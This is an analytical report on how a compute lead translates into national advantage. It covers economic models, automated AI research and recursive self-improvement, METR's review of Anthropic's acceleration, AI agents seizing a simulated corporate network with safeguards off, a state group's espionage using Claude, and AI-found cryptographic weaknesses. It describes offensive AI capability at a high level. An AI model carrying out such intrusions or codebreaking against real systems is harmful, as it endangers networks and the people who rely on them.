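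Economists who expect AI to generate ideas also find that its economic effects could take decades. Agrawal and colleagues cite a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation raises output by only 4% after 20 years and 19% after 40, because the slowest tasks limit everything else. Jones similarly calculates that infinitely productive automation of all mental labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. This matches Amdahl's law, under which removing a third of the work makes the whole job 1.5 times as fast. These figures cover the whole economy, and science could speed up more.

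Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI may reduce the rate of scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet they find no sign that progress sped up. The share of Nobel prizes that went to work from the previous 20 years fell from about 90% in 1970 to about 50% in 2015. Other researchers have found that semiconductors, agriculture and medicine need ever more scientists to keep improving at the same rate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

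AI could slow scientific progress in several ways. It could add to the number of papers, and when there are too many to read, scientists fall back on the famous ones and new ideas go unnoticed. Researchers who use AI tools they do not understand also make mistakes. Before chatbots became common, errors in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool among them. Accurate predictions could also keep a bad theory alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the movements of the planets well by adding more and more small circles to the planets' orbits.

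Under this formula, extra compute could reduce research output. Suppose r is −1, a is 0.5, and ten times the compute leads to so many weak papers that scientists lose half their useful working time sorting through them. L falls to 0.5, and output is 1/(0.05 + 1), or about 0.95, which is 5% less than before.

The effect of more compute on science depends on how scientists use it. Boudou and McKeon found that researchers with more supercomputer time moved towards newer and less popular topics, while Narayanan and Kapoor fear that producing more papers pushes science towards safe topics. Aldighieri and Malpassi found that early computers raised both the number of papers and their citations. But supercomputer time lets scientists attempt calculations they could not do before, whereas chatbots also make it easy to write papers of little value. The past benefits of computing may therefore be a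 poor guide to the effects of chatbots.

The warning applies least to mathematics, where proof checkers catch errors, and more to fields where a wrong result can go unnoticed for years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors and that their argument may not apply to every field. Some of their evidence is also open to question. AlphaFold does not qualify as a breakthrough under one measure they cite, which is based on citations and meant to show how much a paper changes its field. They make a stronger case that paper counts are a bad measure of progress, which is also a problem for most of the supercomputing studies.

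### Discovering first and benefiting first

Because scientists publish, a country that makes more discoveries shares some of the benefit with other countries. Suppose that country A makes 3.2 discoveries for every one that country B makes, and none of them overlap. If neither publishes anything, A has 3.2 times as much new knowledge to use. If both publish half, A can use its own 3.2 discoveries plus 0.5 from B, for a total of 3.7, and B can use its own 1 plus 1.6 from A, for a total of 2.6. A's advantage is then only 1.4 to 1. If both publish 90%, it falls to 1.06 to 1.

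AI results have spread at least as fast as ordinary science. China's Science and Technology Daily described the VP and VNP proofs two days after their release, and anyone could download the papers and the Lean code. AI agents also build on human research, so a laboratory with more compute can be the first to finish work that others have published. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

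A country that learns of a discovery from a paper still needs the means to use it. A published recipe for a better battery helps most where companies can manufacture the battery at scale, and a new drug target helps most where hospitals can run trials quickly. A country with less compute but more factories could benefit more from a discovery than the country whose compute produced it. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that the rival to worry about is one that goes quiet while it puts fusion power on the grid or develops a $500 electric car.

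Governments and companies can also keep results secret. Pruet and colleagues point out that a discovery made inside a data centre may be almost impossible for rivals to see, while a large experimental programme usually leaves traces. Secrecy preserves a lead only until somebody else finds the same thing. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which underlies secure communication online, years before academics found it independently and published it.

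AI could shorten the time a scientific result stays secret. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. It had an answer 88 hours after launching the first agents. If a secret result needs only a good model and a few days of computing, a country whose models are four to nine months behind might find it in about that time. A result that also depends on years of experiments would stay secret longer, because a rival would have to repeat them.

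## Whether a compute lead grows through automated AI research

A compute lead can grow by itself if a country uses its chips to run AI systems that find better ways to build AI. AI probably accounts for most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Published estimates disagree on whether this feedback could keep accelerating progress without more chips or staff. If a rival can copy new methods within a few months, the time it lags behind need not grow, even if it could not have found those methods itself.

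### How the feedback works

In automated AI research, developers run AI agents that write code, suggest ideas and carry out experiments. When the agents find a better method, algorithmic efficiency rises, and the same chips can train a stronger model or run more agents. The stronger model then helps look for the next method. The strong form of this process is known as recursive self-improvement.

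Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, and in six months they find a way to halve the compute that each agent needs. The same chips can then run 20,000 agents. If the 20,000 agents find the next halving in less than six months, progress speeds up. If the easy ideas are gone and the next halving takes them a year, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work.

AI developers already automate some of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce published results using the papers' code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

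### When progress accelerates by itself

Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and eight economists and AI researchers define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They distinguish it from an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, and from full automation of AI research. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI agents improve.

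Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which researchers add to it, and C the capabilities of the best model, progress accelerates by itself when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how existing methods directly affect the search for new ones. It is usually well below one, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The second term measures the feedback through AI, in which better methods make models more capable and more capable models find methods faster. Growth speeds up only if the two terms sum to more than one. This is because the growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, so when A rises by 1%, Ȧ must rise by more than 1% for the rate to increase. If the first term is 0.5, for example, the feedback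 term must exceed 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to this threshold. In their calibration, reaching it would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15% a point, that gap would make researchers roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point.

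Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, which would put the feedback further below the threshold, but they also think the feedback is getting stronger. The result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. If it improves tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7% a point, which the engineers' estimate of 9% would exceed.

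Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that the feedback requires two conditions. AI has to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, or the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. AI also has to do more work with each chip, or a fixed number of chips will be spread thinly over a growing number of tasks.

The first condition looks easier to meet than the second. Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks by using METR's measurements of the longest software task that a model can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which gives a score of 3.45, where anything above one is enough. The second condition scores only 1.07. AI's efficiency at a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort produces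 barely more than a doubling of efficiency.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress caused more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Neither condition includes the amount of compute. A country with a tenth of the chips could therefore also reach a self-sustaining acceleration, but it would run fewer agents and probably get there later.

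### Whether experimental compute is the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which developers need to test new methods. A team whose chips can run ten experiments a week will still run ten if it gets a thousand more agents to propose them. The agents can choose better experiments and stop bad ones early, but eventually the team has to wait for chips.

The problem gets worse as models grow, because a test at 1% of the scale of the largest training run takes ten times as much compute once that run has grown tenfold. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute can run either a tenth as many tests at the leader's scale or the same number of smaller tests, which can miss what matters at large scale. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better methods have made the first stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest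 scales, but only 1.5 times at small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how these companies changed their mix of chips and staff as prices changed. Their basic equation is

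$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their pay, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. Compute and staff can largely replace each other if σ is above one, but each is of little use without the other if σ is near zero.

In this first version, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to the cost of staff, as would be expected if the two were strong substitutes. When a second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate falls to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments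 and researchers almost perfect complements.

The answers differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than pay. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their budget on compute. If the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, they were replacing people with compute as it got cheaper. If it is the price of a full-size experiment, they kept paying more because they could not do without experiments.

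The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments never changes, and they accept that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, which implies a very different ratio.

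Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute will probably not hold research back in the early stages. It takes a formula economists use to predict output from labour and capital and applies it to AI research, keeping compute fixed while the number of AI researchers grows without limit. If compute and researchers are as hard to substitute for each other as machines and workers in American factories, AI progress could become at most six times as fast. The research group considers this limit implausibly low and prefers values for substitutability that allow at least a 32-fold speed-up.

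Forethought gives several reasons. Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought also points out that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so developers could run fewer and fewer full-size experiments, yet methods kept improving.

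The last argument is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about what happens when compute stops growing, because developers kept getting more chips in those years and some of the methods they found work only at large scale. A METR experiment also suggests that extra agents quickly run out of useful things to try. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

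Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines an intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

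Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

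The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. METR could not test the unreleased models itself. The tests are also mostly tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models may not be improving twice as fast at open-ended work.

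METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to the company's growing supply of research chips.

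In informal polls, employees said that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but the pace of progress only doubled. This gap fits the idea that something else limits research, and experimental compute is an obvious candidate. However, METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

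Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to verify.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current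 models.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thinks current models have already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. Anthropic benefits financially if investors believe its research is speeding up, but METR's assessment also suggests that it is.

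Anthropic's staff and total compute also grew while the pace doubled, so the doubling does not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without that growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that each speed-up leads to another, which is the point in dispute.

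### A country with a tenth of the compute

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates have different implications for a country that has as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, and equal weight on compute and people in the production formula, the country could do 46% as much research as its rival and could catch up by employing 2.5 times as many people. If compute and people are perfect complements, it could do only 10% as much, and hiring more researchers would not help.

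Doing less AI research than a rival lengthens a country's lag but does not necessarily make it keep growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a country that always does a tenth as much research as its rival ends up with methods a tenth as efficient. With a tenth of the training compute as well, it has a hundredth of its rival's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year in both countries, the lag stays at 20 months. If the country did 46% as much research, still with a tenth of the training compute, the lag would be 14 months. China's measured lag is only four to nine months, which suggests that its developers copy many of the methods they use.

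While people do AI research, a country with less compute can hire more researchers to make up for running fewer experiments, if labor substitutes easily for experimental compute. Automated research would remove this option. AI researchers run on chips, so a country with a tenth of the compute would have about a tenth as many AI researchers and could run about a tenth as many experiments. Easy substitution would then help the country with more chips, because experimental compute would no longer limit how much its AI researchers could achieve.

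An example shows how the lag could change over three years. Country A always has ten times the compute of country B, and training compute in both grows fivefold a year. They start with equally good methods, which have been improving threefold a year. At these growth rates, B starts 10 months behind. In the first case, methods in both countries keep improving threefold a year. In the other cases, AI doubles A's pace of research in the second year and triples it in the third, so A's methods improve threefold, then ninefold, then 27-fold.

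| What happens in B | Gap in effective compute after three years | B's lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 10 to 1 | 10 months |
| B accelerates as A did, a year later | 90 to 1 | 11 months |
| B does not accelerate | 270 to 1 | 14 months |
| B copies each of A's methods after three months | 23 to 1 | 8 months |

B's lag grows most if it cannot accelerate at all, for example because it has too few chips to run many AI researchers. If B goes through the same acceleration a year later, its lag hardly changes, but A's advantage at any given moment becomes nine times as large, because a lag of 11 months leaves B much further behind when models improve three times as fast.

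Copying shortens the lag to eight months even though B does no research of its own. If B could copy every method immediately, the lag would fall to about six months and the gap would stay at 10 to 1.

The speed of copying therefore matters as much as the strength of the feedback, and automated research could slow copying. A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access. Unlike human researchers, AI agents also do not carry knowledge to a competitor by changing jobs. Anthropic already redacts details of how AI is accelerating its research. But rivals could still steal a method, or find it themselves once they know it exists.

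Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can strengthen an acceleration that would otherwise be too weak to sustain itself. It favours the United States, since China's leading AI companies earn much less from AI. But it works more slowly than the feedback from better software, because chips and data centres take time to build.

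### People and institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that faster AI research would change the world at the same pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI has effects. A country whose models improve 27-fold in a year would still have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and learn which results to trust.

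This argument applies more to what a country can do with its models than to how far ahead those models are. The 270 to 1 gap in the example could open inside data centres before most organisations had changed anything. Institutions can also slow the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and some heads of the leading companies have called for a slower pace.

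Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The advantage from a compute lead could then grow very quickly in those fields while hardly changing how well a country designs a policy or runs a hospital.

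## Cyber attack and codebreaking

Cyber attack and codebreaking are the most direct ways to turn AI compute into power over other states. AI agents can do nearly all of the work in software and learn at once whether an attempt has succeeded, so nobody has to build a factory or run a field trial first. But a tenfold lead in compute gives less than a tenfold advantage, because break-ins are now cheap enough for poor states to attempt thousands of them, and a slightly longer encryption key can offset a codebreaker's extra chips.

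### The UK test of December 2026

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network, called Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive research. It has three separately administered parts, and its protections include software that watches for attacks (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research part without any deliberately planted weakness to exploit.

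UK AISI spent five months building the network for its cyber test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the next version did the same job for about 40% of the price. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

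Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. UK AISI switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in public use. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the computers lacked the latest updates, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems sooner than planned. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The test showed that the models can defeat good defences that nobody is monitoring, but it did not measure how they would do against an alert security team.

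### More computation per attempt

Extra inference compute makes each attempt more likely to succeed. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the tokens a model may use adds about the same number of percentage points to its success rate. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If T is the limit in millions of tokens, a line through those two points is

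$$p(T) = 0.05 + 0.054\,\log_2\frac{T}{2}$$

Ten times the tokens would then add about 18 percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, attempts at the institute's tasks cost $10 on average and always less than $60.

A higher token limit also lets models complete harder tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Giving the best models 20 times the compute, by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, the institute's earlier and easier simulated network.

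Hacking benefits from extra compute because an agent can test each step and recover from its mistakes. Extra tokens soon stopped helping on a benchmark of health questions, where models get little such feedback.

Extending a hacking attempt eventually wastes compute. The security company Irregular, which worked with UK AISI, calculates the cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token limit rises, this cost falls at first, then rises again because the model uses more tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. Past that point, a state with spare compute would do better to start new attempts or choose new targets.

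### Who gains from cheap attacks

At $168 an attempt, $10 million pays for about 60,000 attempts and $100 million for about 600,000. The richer state can attack ten times as many networks, which helps if it does not know where the useful secrets are. But 60,000 is more networks than most governments have a reason to attack. A weaker model is only a small handicap at these prices. If it succeeded once in ten attempts at the same cost per attempt, each success would cost $1,680.

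A cyber attack involves risks and work that the price of tokens does not include. A failed attempt can warn the target and provoke retaliation, so a state whose model succeeds the first time has an advantage. An attacker also needs intelligence analysis to choose targets and make sense of what it steals.

Poorer states still need a good enough model, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but they may have one soon. According to UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released three months later, could also complete it, though less often. If Chinese models remain four to seven months behind at hacking, one could complete Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

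Better software around a model can shorten the wait. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models by how far they get in breaking into a real network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but that a cheap "harness", a program that gives a model tools and directs its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, wants the United States to build "cyber overmatch", but its own result suggests that a lead in models would not be enough.

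Attackers without much compute already use AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

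A state can even use a rival's compute. In November 2025, the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign. The group accessed the model through accounts with Anthropic, so it did not need its own data centre.

### Why longer keys defeat more machines

RSA, one of the most common encryption methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Each user publishes a very large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can read the user's messages, and can check the answer with a single multiplication. The longer the published number, measured in binary digits (bits), the harder it is to factor.

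The public record for factoring an RSA number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition then factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to GPUs, and ran it on idle machines.

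The best known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. The standard estimate of the work it needs to factor a number N is

$$W(N) = \exp\left[\left(\frac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right]$$

The estimate omits a correction that changes slowly with N, so it is better for comparing two lengths than for predicting a running time. For an 896-bit number, ln N is about 621 and the expression in square brackets is about 56.7. Ten times the compute raises the expression by ln 10, or about 2.3, to 59.0. That corresponds to a number of about 982 bits, which is only about 86 bits longer.

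| Length of number | Expression in brackets | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 54.8 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 55.8 | 0.39 |
| 896 bits | 56.7 | 1 |
| 982 bits | 59.0 | 10 |
| 1,024 bits | 60.1 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.0 | 35 billion |

Some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys, and Weis warns that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break them. Both the United States and China have enough chips to do so. A tenfold lead in computing capacity would let one country break ten times as many of these keys, since each has to be factored separately. With this method, the lead is useless against the 2,048-bit keys that are now standard. Defenders can also lengthen their keys. Doubling the length makes decryption roughly eight times slower for the key's owner, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about a billion times harder.

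Better mathematics can speed up factoring by more than any country could by buying chips. Before the number field sieve, the best general method was the quadratic sieve, which takes work roughly proportional to exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) to factor a number N. Standard estimates for the two methods imply that the quadratic sieve would need about 640 times as much work as the number field sieve for an 896-bit number and almost 800 million times as much for a 2,048-bit one.

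AI models have begun to find such improvements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affects systems in use. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other targets AES, the most widely used cipher for stored and transmitted data, but works only against a version that scrambles the data seven times instead of the usual ten. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* puts this attack's gain over earlier human work at 200 to 1,000 times, as much as two or three tenfold increases in compute.

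A compute lead therefore helps a codebreaker mainly by producing a model that can do this mathematics sooner. Codebreakers also benefit when a result is easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can verify a full break like the one on HAWK by running the code, whereas experts must carefully review a speed-up of an attack that is still impractical.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

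On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to adopt the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

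Governments have confirmed the main points. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing the companies' discoveries as well as quantum computers. British officials also confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography in current use. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a separate US statement that there is no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the US government coordinated their statements.

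The companies have not named the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the attacks are practical today or only easier than before. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. The advice and the report are compatible if the attacks are still too slow against keys of that length or work only against some systems. Researchers expect the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

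For now, two compute-rich American companies and the governments they have briefed have details of cryptographic weaknesses that most of the world lacks. This lead may not last long. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. The best Chinese models are four to nine months behind, and some of that time has already passed. Rivals also now know that there is something to find, and a rumour of that kind was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. However, a rival may need a model that is unusually good at cryptography, and the companies have restricted access to their results. Outsiders cannot rule out that another country found the weaknesses first and kept them secret.

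The secret also loses value as people replace the affected cryptography, but not all of its value. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this risk from quantum computers, which applies equally here. Information is in danger if

$$x + y > z$$

where x is how long it must stay secret, y is how long the move to new cryptography takes, and z is how long an adversary needs to find a working attack. If Anthropic finishes its move in seven months and a rival finds an attack in nine, the last messages sent under the old system are safe only if they need to stay secret for less than two months. Diplomatic and military secrets often have to last for decades. A state that has recorded a lot of foreign traffic could thus gain more from the discovery than the country that made it, even with far less compute.

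The United States could have kept the weaknesses to itself, but its own networks use the same cryptography. The government called for a fast repair to protect those networks, which meant giving up part of a possible intelligence advantage. The public statements don't show whether American agencies will use the weaknesses against others in the meantime.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of the flaws recorded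 in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025.

Software makers are also fixing flaws faster than ever. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed over a thousand flaws in its core, the kernel, that same month.

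But finding flaws is easier to automate than getting them repaired. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of the flaws on Anthropic's public list of those its models had found. Of the 5,083 flaws, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. The rest were with the software's maintainers, who have to confirm each flaw and write a repair that does not break anything else. Every user then has to install the repair.

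Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that AI will favour attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital cannot let an agent change its systems at will. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). Some of these companies sell the tools they urge others to use, but the NCSC has given similar warnings.

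A country with more compute can search its software for flaws before its rivals have equally good models. If they are four to seven months behind, it has about that long to get the repairs installed. Extra chips do not make a hospital update its computers any faster. Much of the benefit also goes to other countries, because a repair to Linux protects Chinese servers as well as American ones. The country could instead keep a flaw secret for use in an attack, but this leaves its own computers exposed to anyone else who finds it.

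## Weapons research, intelligence and military operations

A compute lead helps armed forces less directly than it helps hackers, because people have to build, test and deliver weapons and decide when to use them. In the Iran war of 2026, American forces chose targets faster than ever before. Outdated records, too little time for checking and eventually a shortage of targets limited them, but nothing published suggests that they ran short of chips.

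### Submarines that must stay hidden until the 2080s

Three NATO countries and Russia keep part of their nuclear arsenals on submarines. The United States began work on its Columbia-class submarines around 2010 and expects to use them into the 2080s. In Pruet and colleagues' scenario, where progress is ten times faster from 2030, the sensors that planners expected in 2085 would arrive by about 2036, early in the first submarine's service life.

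Pruet and colleagues describe one way AI could make submarines easier to detect. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and superconductors are exceptionally good at detecting such distortions. But they have to be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. If AI helped researchers find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, a navy could spread sensors across large areas of ocean.

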